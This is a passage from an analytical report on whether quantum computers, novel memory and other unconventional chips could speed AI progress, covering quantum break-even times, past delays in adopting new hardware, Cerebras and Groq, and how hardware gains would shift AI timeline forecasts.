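|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | N² | 28 hours | 3,200 years |
| Cubic | N³ | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Quartic | N⁴ | 0.02 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Exponential | 2ᴺ | 0.0004 seconds | 0.0006 seconds |

The example assumes that one quantum step does the same work as one classical step, that the chips can divide the work perfectly, and that loading the data takes no time. The first assumption favors the quantum computer, which needs hundreds of gates for a single multiplication. For a quadratic speedup, the break-even time is c/q², where c and q are the classical and quantum speeds in steps per second, so a quantum computer that is ten times slower takes 100 times as long to break even. At Babbush and colleagues' 170 microseconds per step, breaking even with a single chip would take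 11 months.

The right number of chips to compare with one quantum computer depends on price, and a million may seem too many. If a quantum computer cost as much as 1,000 GPUs, the break-even time would be about three years. Buying more quantum computers would help less than buying more GPUs. With a quadratic speedup, search time grows with the square root of the number of possibilities, so 100 quantum computers that split a search evenly finish only ten times sooner than one.

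Babbush and colleagues give the more realistic example of simulated annealing, an optimization method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the useful ones. For a problem with 512 variables, one step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on a single processor core. The quantum computer matches the core's total running time only after 320 days, on a problem that would take the core 4 × 10¹⁵ steps. Most problems of this size need far fewer steps, so the quantum computer would rarely be faster.

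Hoefler and colleagues allow two weeks for a calculation and estimate how many floating-point operations the function evaluated at each step of the algorithm can require. For a quadratic speedup, the limit is 0.2 operations, less than a single multiplication. The limit rises to 45,800 for a cubic speedup and 2.8 million for a quartic one. They therefore rule out many current proposals for quantum machine-learning training, which offer only quadratic speedups.

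Faster error correction could change these results, since a tenfold gain in quantum speed makes the break-even time for quadratic speedups 100 times shorter. Babbush and colleagues considered gates more than ten times faster and still found quadratic speedups impractical for early machines. A 1,000-fold gain in quantum speed would cut the break-even time against a million chips to about a day. But ordinary chips keep improving, and each tenfold gain in their speed makes the break-even time ten times longer.

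### When large machines might arrive

In 2020, Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel extrapolated the number and quality of superconducting qubits. They gave less than a 5% chance that anyone would demonstrate error-corrected computation with such qubits before 2026, even as a proof of concept. They also gave less than a 5% chance that a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, would exist before 2039.

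The forecast for 2026 looks right. By then, Google had stored information in a logical qubit whose error rate fell as the error-correcting code grew, but it had not built a long-lived logical qubit or a gate between two of them. The forecast for 2039 is less certain, because researchers have found methods that would need fewer qubits to break encryption. In 2019 the leading estimate was 20 million physical qubits. PostQuantum cites a 2025 estimate of about 1,400 logical qubits and just under a million physical ones.

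Google's final machine would also have a million qubits, so the forecast could be wrong by a decade if Google met its 2029 date. To get there from Willow's 105 qubits in three years, Google would have to multiply the number by about 21 every year. If the number doubled every year instead, it would reach a million around 2040. Progress may come in jumps, because a company that has built one good module can make many copies. Still, Google's chip had 54 qubits in 2019, and most of the progress since then has been in quality.

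IBM's target for 2029 is smaller and therefore more believable. But the two sampling experiments on IBM's machines in 2026 used chips with only 156 and 120 physical qubits. Researchers discarded nearly all runs from the first, and the second produced mostly noise. A computer with a few hundred logical qubits seems possible in the early 2030s. One large enough for broad use in chemistry will probably take longer unless the overhead of error correction falls sharply.

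### Chemistry, materials and training data

Quantum computers are much better suited to simulating molecules and materials than to running neural networks. A molecule can be described by a short list of atoms and their positions, but calculating exactly how its electrons behave can take exponentially many steps on an ordinary computer. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising uses because the input is small and the possible speedup is large.

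Such calculations could improve AI hardware by leading to better materials, such as a metal that allows magnetic memory to be written with less current. The hardware would improve only after engineers had turned the material into a product.

Gate speed also limits how much AI training data a quantum computer could produce. At 170 microseconds per gate, a billion gates in a row take 47 hours and a trillion take more than five years. With 10-microsecond gates, the times fall to about 3 hours and 116 days. Such run times would be acceptable for one important molecule, but AI models usually learn from many examples. A single quantum computer that took 47 hours per example would need over five years to produce 1,000. Quantum-generated data would therefore be most valuable where a few very accurate results can correct a large set of approximate ones that take less computation.

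Tomašev and colleagues cite proofs that data from quantum computers can let ordinary models solve some problems that ordinary computation alone can't solve efficiently. The proofs don't show that these problems include the tasks people use language models for.

Simulation methods for ordinary computers also keep improving. In 2026 a quantum processor simulated the Fermi-Hubbard model, a simplified description of electrons in a material, and measured how 7,260 quantities changed over time. *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation…'* (Ouyang, Chi and Chan, 2026) reproduced all of them faster and more accurately with a modest amount of ordinary computation, and continued the simulation for longer than the quantum experiment. The simulated material was a one-dimensional chain, which is much easier to simulate than a two- or three-dimensional material.

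### How AI helps to build quantum computers

So far, AI has helped quantum computing more than the reverse. One example is its use in the decoder, which has to infer errors from a constant stream of check results. Finding the best answer is extremely hard in general, and real chips have errors that affect neighboring qubits or several rounds of checks in a row. The decoder also has to keep up with the chip. If a superconducting chip completes a round every microsecond and the decoder takes two microseconds to process it, the backlog grows throughout the calculation.

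Google's 2024 AlphaQubit is a neural network that learns to decode from example syndromes. Tomašev and colleagues say it was the first machine-learning decoder to perform almost as well as theoretically possible on surface codes of intermediate size. Its successor, AlphaQubit 2, works on large codes and takes less than a microsecond per round. It also handles color codes, for which conventional decoders had been either slow or inaccurate.

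A better decoder allows a smaller code for the same logical error rate. If it reduced the code distance from 31 to 27, each logical qubit would need 1,458 physical qubits instead of 1,922, or 24% fewer. Toffoli gates would also take 13% less time, because the number of rounds is proportional to the distance.

Designing new codes could bring larger gains. Researchers usually consider only codes for which they have a fast decoder, so decoders that learn from data let them consider more. AI systems have found efficient codes through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many designs and receives a score for each. Tomašev and colleagues think such work could bring logical qubits sooner and make programs run orders of magnitude faster, though they call this speculative. Such a speedup would help far more than a few extra qubits, because the break-even time for a quadratic speedup falls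 with the square of the quantum computer's speed.

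## How long new hardware takes to reach data centers

New computing hardware has usually taken more than ten years to get from a first working device to large-scale use, which is longer than developers tend to expect. In 2008 Toshiba expected MRAM to replace DRAM in 2015, according to MRAM-Info's *MRAM history*, but in 2026 DRAM still holds the weights of most large models. This record is a reason to be cautious about the dates that companies such as Extropic, Vaire and IBM give for their own devices.

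### Four earlier technologies

The table covers spin-transfer-torque magnetic memory (STT-MRAM), high-bandwidth memory (HBM), extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography and 3D XPoint. EUV lithography prints circuit patterns with light of a very short wavelength. 3D XPoint, from Intel and Micron, was a memory that kept its data without power and fell between DRAM and flash storage in speed and price.

| Technology | First working device | First product | Volume use | Years to product | Years to volume use |
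|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STT-MRAM | 2005 | 2015 | about 2019 | 10 | 14 |
| HBM | 2007 | 2015 | about 2020 | 8 | 13 |
| EUV lithography | 1986 | 2013 | 2019 | 27 | 33 |
| 3D XPoint | 2015 (announcement) | 2017 | never | 2 | – |

The starting points are only roughly comparable. The 2007 date for HBM refers to early stacking prototypes. The two-year figure for 3D XPoint is too low because it starts at the announcement, and Intel and Micron had worked on the technology before then.

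The MRAM maker Everspin sent out samples of the first commercial STT chip in November 2012, according to Engadget's *Everspin throws first ST-MRAM chips down, launches commercial spin-torque memory era* (2012). *STT-MRAM* (Andre, 2019) dates production of the 64-megabit chip to 2015 and of a one-gigabit chip to 2019. A single HBM stack from 2023 holds 36 gigabytes, nearly 300 times the 128 megabytes that a one-gigabit chip holds.

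STT-MRAM found a large market as a replacement for flash memory inside microcontrollers, the small processors in cars and appliances. All About Circuits' *MRAM Basics* explains that flash needs about 10 volts to write, while circuits in a 22-nanometer process run below one volt. Flash also adds 9 to 18 patterning steps at 28 nanometers, compared with about three for MRAM. Manufacturers adopted MRAM where flash had stopped working well, but DRAM never had a similar problem.

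HBM also solved a power problem that the older memory could not. In 2009, AMD calculated that graphics memory would take up more and more of a processor's fixed power budget (AMD, 2016). HBM delivered 43 gigabytes per second per watt, four times as much as the memory it replaced. AMD's first HBM processor still sold poorly because the memory was expensive, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix* (2025). Nvidia put HBM into a data-center GPU in 2016, but SK hynix says demand picked up only in 2020, when AI systems began to require it.

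3D XPoint reached customers but still failed. It cost more per bit than flash and was slower than DRAM, so few buyers had a use for it (Smith, 2022, *Intel To Wind Down Optane Memory Business*). Micron stopped development in 2021, citing "insufficient market validation" (Tom's Hardware, *Micron to Sell 3D XPoint Memory Fab and Cease Further Development*). Intel followed in 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory. It had already lost an estimated $7 billion (Gwennap, *Intel Finally Gives Up on Optane*).

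The table is too optimistic because three of its four technologies succeeded. If three of ten laboratory devices reached volume use after 13 years and the other seven never did, a table of the successes would show a 13-year delay but not that a new device had only a 30% chance of reaching volume use. The table also has a smaller pessimistic bias. EUV is famous partly for being late, while improvements that went smoothly, such as a new generation of GPUs, rarely appear in such lists.

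### What fills the years

Much of the time goes into yield, the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random on a wafer (the silicon disc on which manufacturers print chips), the share of chips without a defect is

Y = exp(−A × D),

where A is the chip's area and D the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose a new magnetic layer adds one defect per 10 square centimeters. A microcontroller of half a square centimeter loses 5% of its yield, but an AI chip of 8 square centimeters loses 55%. New devices therefore tend to start in small chips, and large processors have to wait until the process is much cleaner. Finocchio, Incorvia and colleagues (2024), in *Roadmap for unconventional computing with nanotechnology*, name sensitivity to defects, differences between devices and thermal noise as the main obstacles for magnetic technologies.

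Factories also restrict new materials, because traces of some metals can ruin transistors made on the same equipment. STT-MRAM avoids most of this problem, since manufacturers can add it without changing the steps that make the transistors. 3D XPoint memory needed unusual materials, and only one factory was equipped to mass-produce it. AnandTech's *Micron Abandons 3D XPoint Memory Technology* reports that Intel's orders never filled this factory, and the unused capacity cost Micron over $400 million a year. After Micron sold the factory, Intel had nowhere to make the memory in volume.

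The machines and tools for a new process also take years to develop. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) describes how the Dutch company ASML developed EUV machines. To produce the light, a laser has to hit 50,000 tin droplets per second, each one twice. ASML delivered a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010, but its light source was too weak to print wafers fast enough to be economical. Chipmakers meanwhile had to adapt their light-sensitive coatings, pattern masks and design software, and a change in one often required changes in the others. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, although an ASML executive had once predicted volume production in 2006.

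Many of these steps have to happen in sequence. AMD and its partners built more than 15 prototypes in 8.5 years of work on stacked memory, about one every seven months, and used each one to test what they had learned from earlier ones.

Software comes last and can take as long to develop as the chip itself. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a programming library with more than 3,000 operations. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The xPU-athalon* that the AI chips of Groq and SambaNova, two American start-ups, support only a few hundred of them. Getting a version of Llama to run on nine racks of Groq chips took about a year and a half, and even then the chips ran only models that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand.

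Finally, customers want proof that a supplier will still be selling the hardware in five years. A buyer who adapted its servers to 3D XPoint memory had to redesign them after Intel began winding down the product in 2022.

### The hardware lottery

A new chip can also fail because the AI methods of its time suit another kind of chip. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they fit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the basic training method by the 1960s and applied it to image networks in 1989, but deep networks became widely accepted only after 2010. She attributes the delay partly to ordinary processors, which handled matrix multiplication badly. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team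 did the same with two cores and four GPUs, which engineers had developed for video games.

Special chips for neural networks existed long before that, including an analog one in 1991. They disappeared because each new version was expensive and there was no mass market to pay for it.

The way transformers are trained fits Hooker's argument well. Earlier recurrent networks read text one word at a time because each step depended on the result of the previous one. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training text together in large matrix multiplications, which keeps a GPU busy. Text generation suits GPUs less well because of the memory wall, but developers kept the transformer, and manufacturers responded with faster memory and larger groups of chips. A good fit with GPUs therefore explains at most part of the transformer's success. To test the argument properly, researchers would have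 to put equal effort into several kinds of model, each on hardware designed for it, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to study.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware before it is widely available, which would also create a market for it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers could hold back text diffusion models, which lost less accuracy on Feng and colleagues' noisy analog chips.

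The hardware lottery slows adoption of any device that needs its own kind of model, because chipmakers hesitate to build the device until such models are popular, and researchers hesitate to develop the models until the chips exist. Extropic's p-bits have this problem, whereas photonic processors and analog memory arrays at least do the matrix multiplications that current models use.

### Cerebras and Groq

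Cerebras and Groq show how long adoption takes for hardware that doesn't depend on new physics. Both use standard digital silicon in an unusual layout and keep the model's weights in SRAM instead of HBM. Cerebras makes a single processor from nearly a whole wafer, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Groq's first chip has only 0.23 gigabytes, so a large model needs hundreds of chips, and every data transfer is scheduled in advance.

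| | Cerebras | Groq |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | 2016 | 2016 |
| First chip | 2019 | about 2020 |
| First very large AI deal | January 2026, with OpenAI | December 2025, with Nvidia |
| Years from founding to that deal | 10 | 9 |

Cerebras had working chips after three years, but it had few customers. When it first tried to go public in 2024, the vast majority of its revenue came from one company, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In 2025, two UAE-based entities still provided 86% of its $510 million in revenue (Burke, *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, 2026). OpenAI then ordered 750 megawatts of computing power through 2028 to get faster responses from its models (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing*, 2026). Burke values the agreement at $20 billion, about 39 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue.

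In November 2026 Cerebras reported quarterly core revenue of $230.9 million, up 70% from a year earlier, and a new contract with Microsoft. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) puts the company's order backlog at $26 billion, much of it from OpenAI. Spending on all AI chips rises almost as fast, by about 68% a year, if the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year. Cerebras has therefore roughly kept its share of the market, which was about 0.3% of the $196 billion spent on AI chips in 2025.

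Groq had a harder time. Design problems kept its second chip, intended for a Samsung factory, from becoming a product, according to SemiAnalysis. Nvidia then licensed Groq's technology for roughly $20 billion, according to insideHPC's *Cerebras Scores $10B Deal with OpenAI* (2026). It also hired Groq's founder. Three months later Nvidia presented a new Groq chip, though Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) assumes that most of the development happened before the deal. Nvidia planned to sell the chip in racks of 256 from the second half of 2026, for use alongside its GPUs.

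Golden and colleagues tested such designs on Llama-3.1-8B with few simultaneous requests. Cerebras's CS-3 produced each token 4.4 times as fast as an H100. Groq was 3.3 times as fast and SambaNova 2.1 times, although the researchers had to test those two through online services. For large batches, SambaNova and conventional chips such as the H100 and Google's TPU do better, according to their model.

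They also write that Cerebras, SambaNova and Intel's Gaudi have "10-60% higher idle power" than GPUs, measured in percentage points of each machine's rated power. An idle GPU draws 20% of its rated power, Gaudi 30%, SambaNova 40% and Cerebras 80%. If a machine runs at full power half the time and idles the rest, idling adds 20% to a GPU's energy per token and 80% to a Cerebras system's. According to Golden and colleagues, Cerebras's CS-3 has to be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s.

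Moving a byte across a Cerebras wafer takes about 34,000 times less energy than sending it from one H100 to another. This saving helps most when the model fits on one wafer. A trillion-parameter model that Epoch AI uses as an example would need at least 12 wafers, or about 2,200 of Groq's first chips.

Some of the measurements are of old hardware, including the first generation of Gaudi, but outdated technology is part of the problem for small chipmakers. Cerebras's newest system, from August 2026, still uses a 5-nanometer process (Sacra), while the leading AI chips are moving to 3 nanometers.

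### What could shorten or lengthen the delay

Using existing factories saves the most time. Hooker cites two to three years and $30 to $80 million for a new chip design, but 10 to 20 years for hardware based on new materials. Extropic's p-bits use ordinary transistors, and TSMC makes TetraMem's resistive-memory chips, so both companies can avoid building a factory, which cost about $7 billion in 2017.

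Shortages can also help new hardware enter the market. Cerebras's chief executive told analysts that long waiting times for GPUs create an opening for his company. Epoch AI reports that Micron's executive vice president called the gap between memory supply and demand the largest in his 25 years in the industry. But a shortage helps only suppliers that can deliver while it lasts. The HBM shortage may ease after 2027, too soon to help SOT-MRAM, which is still being tested in small arrays. The new HBM factories that memory makers are building could make conventional memory cheap by the time a rival is ready.

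AI companies could easily afford more attempts to develop new hardware. Intel lost an estimated $7 billion on 3D XPoint over several years, which is less than two weeks of spending on AI chips at the 2025 rate. Money can pay for several prototypes at once, but it can't do much to speed up steps that depend on earlier results. Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2012 to help pay for EUV research, and the first products still took another seven years. Software development may speed up more. Golden and colleagues note that language models can write optimized code for new chips in a fraction of the time human engineers need, and AI could also speed up hardware design.

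Commitments to conventional data centers slow the adoption of new hardware, but the chips already installed are a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Old chips also quickly become a small share of total computing capacity. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be 39 times as large after four years, and nearly all of it would be new.

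Buyers also make longer-lasting commitments, signing supply contracts years ahead and designing buildings, cooling and networks around particular racks. Engineers who know Nvidia's software have little reason to learn another system for a small gain. Fast market growth also makes it harder for a newcomer to gain share, because its production has to grow even faster than the market.

### A range for each kind of device

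The ranges below are rough judgments, counted from late 2026. Sizeable use means a device is in at least 1% of the AI computing hardware ordered in a year. Cerebras took seven years to get from its first chip to the OpenAI contract and is still below this level. The earliest dates are therefore six or seven years after the first commercial chip, unless a large manufacturer already makes the device. For devices with new materials, the estimate is instead 8 to 14 years after the first useful array, based on HBM and STT-MRAM.

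| Device | Starting point | Sizeable use in AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Optical links between chips | Production hardware in 2025 | 2026–2029 |
| DRAM with added arithmetic circuits | Working server in 2026 | 2028–2033 |
| Digital neuromorphic chips | System of 35,000 chips | 2032–2040 |
| Magnetic memory on AI chips | 64-kilobit array in 2025 | 2033–2040 |
| Analog in-memory chips | Chips for small devices in 2026 | 2033–2042 |
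| Optical arithmetic | Commercial systems due in 2027 | 2033–2042 |
| P-bit chips | Early access due in 2027 | 2034–2045 |
| Reversible chips | Product planned for 2027 or 2028 | 2035–2045 |
| Magnetic neurons and synapses | Simulations and small networks | after 2040 |

Each range assumes that the device succeeds, and most devices in the lower rows probably won't. The range for p-bits ends late because developers would have to change their models as well as their chips. Neuromorphic chips already work, so the main question is whether they save enough energy at large batch sizes. Magnetic memory could arrive earlier than its range if TSMC decided to offer the SOT version alongside the STT memory that foundries already sell, because the junctions and much of the testing would carry over.

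Quantum computers don't fit the table, since a single machine could be useful well before the technology reached a 1% share. They might begin supplying valuable training data on molecules between about 2032 and 2045, depending on how quickly error correction improves. Running language models on them has no comparable date, because their arithmetic would be too slow even if companies built the machines on schedule.

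## What a hardware breakthrough would do to AI forecasts

Most unconventional devices wouldn't reach sizeable use in AI data centers until the 2030s, if they succeed at all. Some forecasters expect AI to change drastically before then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. A device can bring such a milestone forward only if it arrives before the milestone is reached, and the size of the effect depends on how fast AI is already improving.

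Forecasting models usually measure progress in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient and developers use five times as much computation, effective compute rises 15-fold. In these models, better hardware increases the amount of physical computation.

### Converting a gain into years

Suppose AI developers multiply the computation in their largest training runs by g every year, and a new device lets the same budget buy G times as much. Without the device, they would reach the same amount after t years, where gᵗ = G. The device therefore saves

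t = ln G / ln g

years. At the recent fivefold yearly growth, tenfold cheaper computation saves 1.4 years. If budgets stopped growing and only price-performance improved, at 49% a year, it would save 5.8 years.

| Gain from the device (G) | Growth of 10.7× a year | 5× a year | 2× a year | 1.49× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 3 months | 5.5 months |
| 2.2× | 4 months | 6 months | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
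| 10× | 1.0 year | 1.4 years | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 100× | 1.9 years | 2.9 years | 6.6 years | 11.5 years |

The first row is for an otherwise unchanged AI chip with memory that is ten times cheaper, and the second is for a device that cuts 60% of the cost by a factor of ten.

If a tenfold gain had a 10% chance of arriving in time to matter, the expected shift in the forecast would be a tenth of the full shift, or about 7 weeks at fivefold annual growth and 7 months at 1.49-fold annual growth. The 10% is an arbitrary illustration, not an estimate for any particular device. The actual shift would be either the full amount or, nine times out of ten, zero, so the average is not itself a possible outcome.

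The formula makes several generous assumptions. One is that G is the gain over the chips on sale when the device arrives. If a device is 100 times better value than today's chips but takes ten years to arrive, chip improvement at the present rate will shrink its advantage to 1.9-fold, which saves less than five months at fivefold growth.

It also assumes that everyone switches at once. If buyers spend 1% of their hardware budget on a device with ten times the price-performance, their total computation rises by 9%, which saves just under three weeks. At a 10% share, the saving is about five months. The time saved also can't exceed the time left before the milestone.

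It is less clear which growth rate to use. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives 10.7-fold yearly growth for effective compute, twice the growth of training computation alone. That is the right rate if algorithms improve independently of hardware. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so extra hardware may also speed up algorithmic progress.

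*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which slower compute growth also slows the discovery of better algorithms. It predicts AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. In tests on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Those tests compare finished models, so they don't show directly that less compute would slow the discovery of better algorithms. If the link is real, though, compute growth determines the rate of other progress, and 1.4 years is a better estimate than 1.0 for a tenfold gain.

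### Cotra's forecast from 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative AI, one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her report, often called Bio Anchors, used biological comparisons, such as the computation in a human brain, to estimate how much computation training would take. The report is now mainly of historical interest, but later forecasters reused much of its structure in their own models.

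*Transformative AI and Compute* explains that Cotra projected the computation available in each year by multiplying the FLOP a dollar buys by the dollars a developer would spend and by the gain from better algorithms. In her projection, each factor grows exponentially and then levels off. FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off by 2100, after a million-fold gain.

Cotra suggested how computation could become about 144 times cheaper over roughly 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3 and designs specialized for AI a factor of 6. Lower markups, larger-scale production and spreading research costs over longer product cycles would each contribute a factor of 2. None of these gains requires a new kind of device, but the million-fold gain probably does, because even free chips running at the CMOS efficiency ceiling would give buyers only about 2,300 times as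 much computation per dollar as an H100.

If FLOP per dollar doubled every five years instead of every 2.5, it would rise 32-fold between 2025 and 2050 instead of 1,024-fold. In Cotra's model, spending levels off by 2050 at about 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and effective compute is then growing only about 1.6-fold a year. Making up the missing factor of 32 would take nearly eight years. If hardware otherwise followed her original forecast, a tenfold hardware gain at that stage would save about four years.

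Cotra thought the hardware forecast was probably the least informed part of her model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* adds that she spent most of her time on the computation a transformative AI would need and relatively little on prices, spending and algorithms.

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to about 2040. Both dates now look late. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her model implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, a third of the actual rate. Hardware price-performance recently grew 1.49-fold a year, while Cotra had expected 1.32-fold, but this difference explains only about 11% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Spending and algorithms explain the rest.

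Cotra's more recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human about 24 hours. By March, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could already do so at tasks of about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative.

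### Davidson's model from 2023

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model builds on Cotra's report but lets AI speed up its own development. According to Open Philanthropy, it simulates how both human investment and AI automation affect research. Davidson divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. Chips therefore get cheaper partly because of AI progress, while in Cotra's model their price falls along a fixed curve.

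Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* starts from a rented Nvidia A100 that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a dollar an hour, or 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At a common estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the human brain, running the equivalent of one brain would cost $10 an hour. Hardware with ten times the price-performance would cut this to $1.

Davidson distinguishes between tasks that AI can do and tasks that it could fully automate, and the running cost affects how many tasks are in the second group. If an AI can do half of all office work but there are only enough chips to run one copy, human workers keep their jobs. Better hardware therefore helps in two ways, by allowing larger training runs and by letting more copies of the finished model work at once.

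Economic output would grow proportionally less than the number of AI copies. Davidson writes that going from 100 billion to a trillion human-level AIs might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two, because builders would still need materials and machines. In his model, even unlimited thinking would raise GDP only about fourfold if equipment and technology stayed fixed.

With Davidson's preferred settings, his model forecasts that AI could do virtually all cognitive tasks by 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements in 2025 and got a date of 2030. A single hardware gain changes the date less when everything else grows faster. Before automation becomes important, a tenfold hardware gain would bring the date forward by 1.8 years at the original growth rate of about 3.6-fold a year, but by only about one year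 at the measured rate of 10.7-fold.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, maintains one of the most detailed current models of AI progress. The model predicts when AI will fully automate coding at a leading AI company, when it will surpass the best human AI researchers, and how long it will then take to reach superintelligence.

The forecasters set compute growth in advance, so AI in the model can't speed it up by designing better chips. For an earlier version of the model, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, with chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient and production growing 1.65-fold. If chips stopped becoming more efficient but software still improved fivefold a year, five years of progress would take 5.7 years.

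AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) shows how much the compute forecast matters. When the group lowered its projections for the leading company's computing power and staff, its forecast date for full coding automation moved about one year later. Accounting for the computing power needed for experiments, which the earlier model had ignored, delayed the date by another year.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the model's 33 parameters to eight. Software efficiency S increases at the rate

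S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and C is the computing power. When half the tasks are automated, people can put twice as much effort into each remaining one. The exponents α and ζ are below 1, so doubling the number of researchers or the computing power less than doubles the rate. With a higher β, the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster. As effective compute, C × S, grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve. In the simplified model, C grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Its growth then drops to twofold a year and slows to 1.25-fold by 2058.

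With every parameter at the middle of METR's range, AI automates 99% of AI research in early 2033, close to the late-2032 median of METR's simulations. If computing power jumped tenfold at the start of 2030, the date would move 2.4 years earlier, to about September 2030. The formula ln G / ln g would give only 1.3 years because it leaves out the resulting speedup in research. The same jump at the start of 2032 would move the date about one year earlier, since little more than a year would remain.

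The estimate of 2.4 years is probably too high. It assumes that computing power increases tenfold everywhere overnight, but factories would need years to replace the old chips. In this estimate, software research also briefly runs almost six times as fast, with no delay for planning experiments or training new models. The full AI Futures Model treats staff and computing power as harder to substitute for each other, so its result should be smaller.

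### Hardware gains compared with software progress

Better software lowers the cost of AI much faster than better chips do. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Chip price-performance improves by 49% a year, which accounts for only about 16% of that decline on a logarithmic scale.

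The remainder is not all software, since companies may also cut prices because of competition. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects using prices from April 2024 to late 2025. For models that offered the best value at the time, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open models, which leave less room for high margins because any provider can run them. After dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold price drop a year to algorithms.

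Algorithms' threefold gain per year is still much larger than the 1.49-fold gain from chips. Algorithms alone would deliver a tenfold saving in 2.1 years, compared with 5.8 for chips. But progress varies widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. For software engineering, Gundlach and colleagues had 21 data points, too few to rule out zero progress.

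The price of reaching an old benchmark score can also fall without progress at the frontier. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which makes existing abilities cheaper without making new ones easier to reach. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running the benchmarks stayed level or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Cheaper hardware would probably have the same effect, because developers would spend the savings on more computation.

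AI researchers have given hardware a larger role. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked them how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if any one of five inputs, including hardware, funding, data and algorithms, had grown half as much. For hardware, this meant the cost of computing falling fivefold instead of 20-fold, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. Respondents thought this change would have slowed progress the most.

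The formula gives a much smaller effect. A missing factor of four would delay progress by about ten months at fivefold annual growth, less than a tenth of the decade. The researchers may have been thinking of indirect effects. Without cheap GPUs, fewer groups could have tried deep networks, and investors might have had less reason to pay for large ones. Still, their answers are opinions about a hypothetical past, and wording strongly affected answers in the same survey. The AI Futures Project notes that the survey's median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined it.

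### If AI arrives before the new hardware

Recent forecasts leave little time for new devices. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland's median date for fully automated coding was January 2030, Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029. By November they expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

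The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of that happening by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

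If these forecasts are right, magnetic memory, analog chips and p-bits will all arrive at least five years after the milestone, so even a 100-fold gain in the 2030s would not change its date. Only devices that are nearly ready, such as optical links between chips, could change that date.

But these forecasts change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April 2026. A tenfold hardware gain would cause a shift of about the same size at fivefold growth. In December 2025, changes to the model had made the date three to five years later than in the version behind *AI 2027*.

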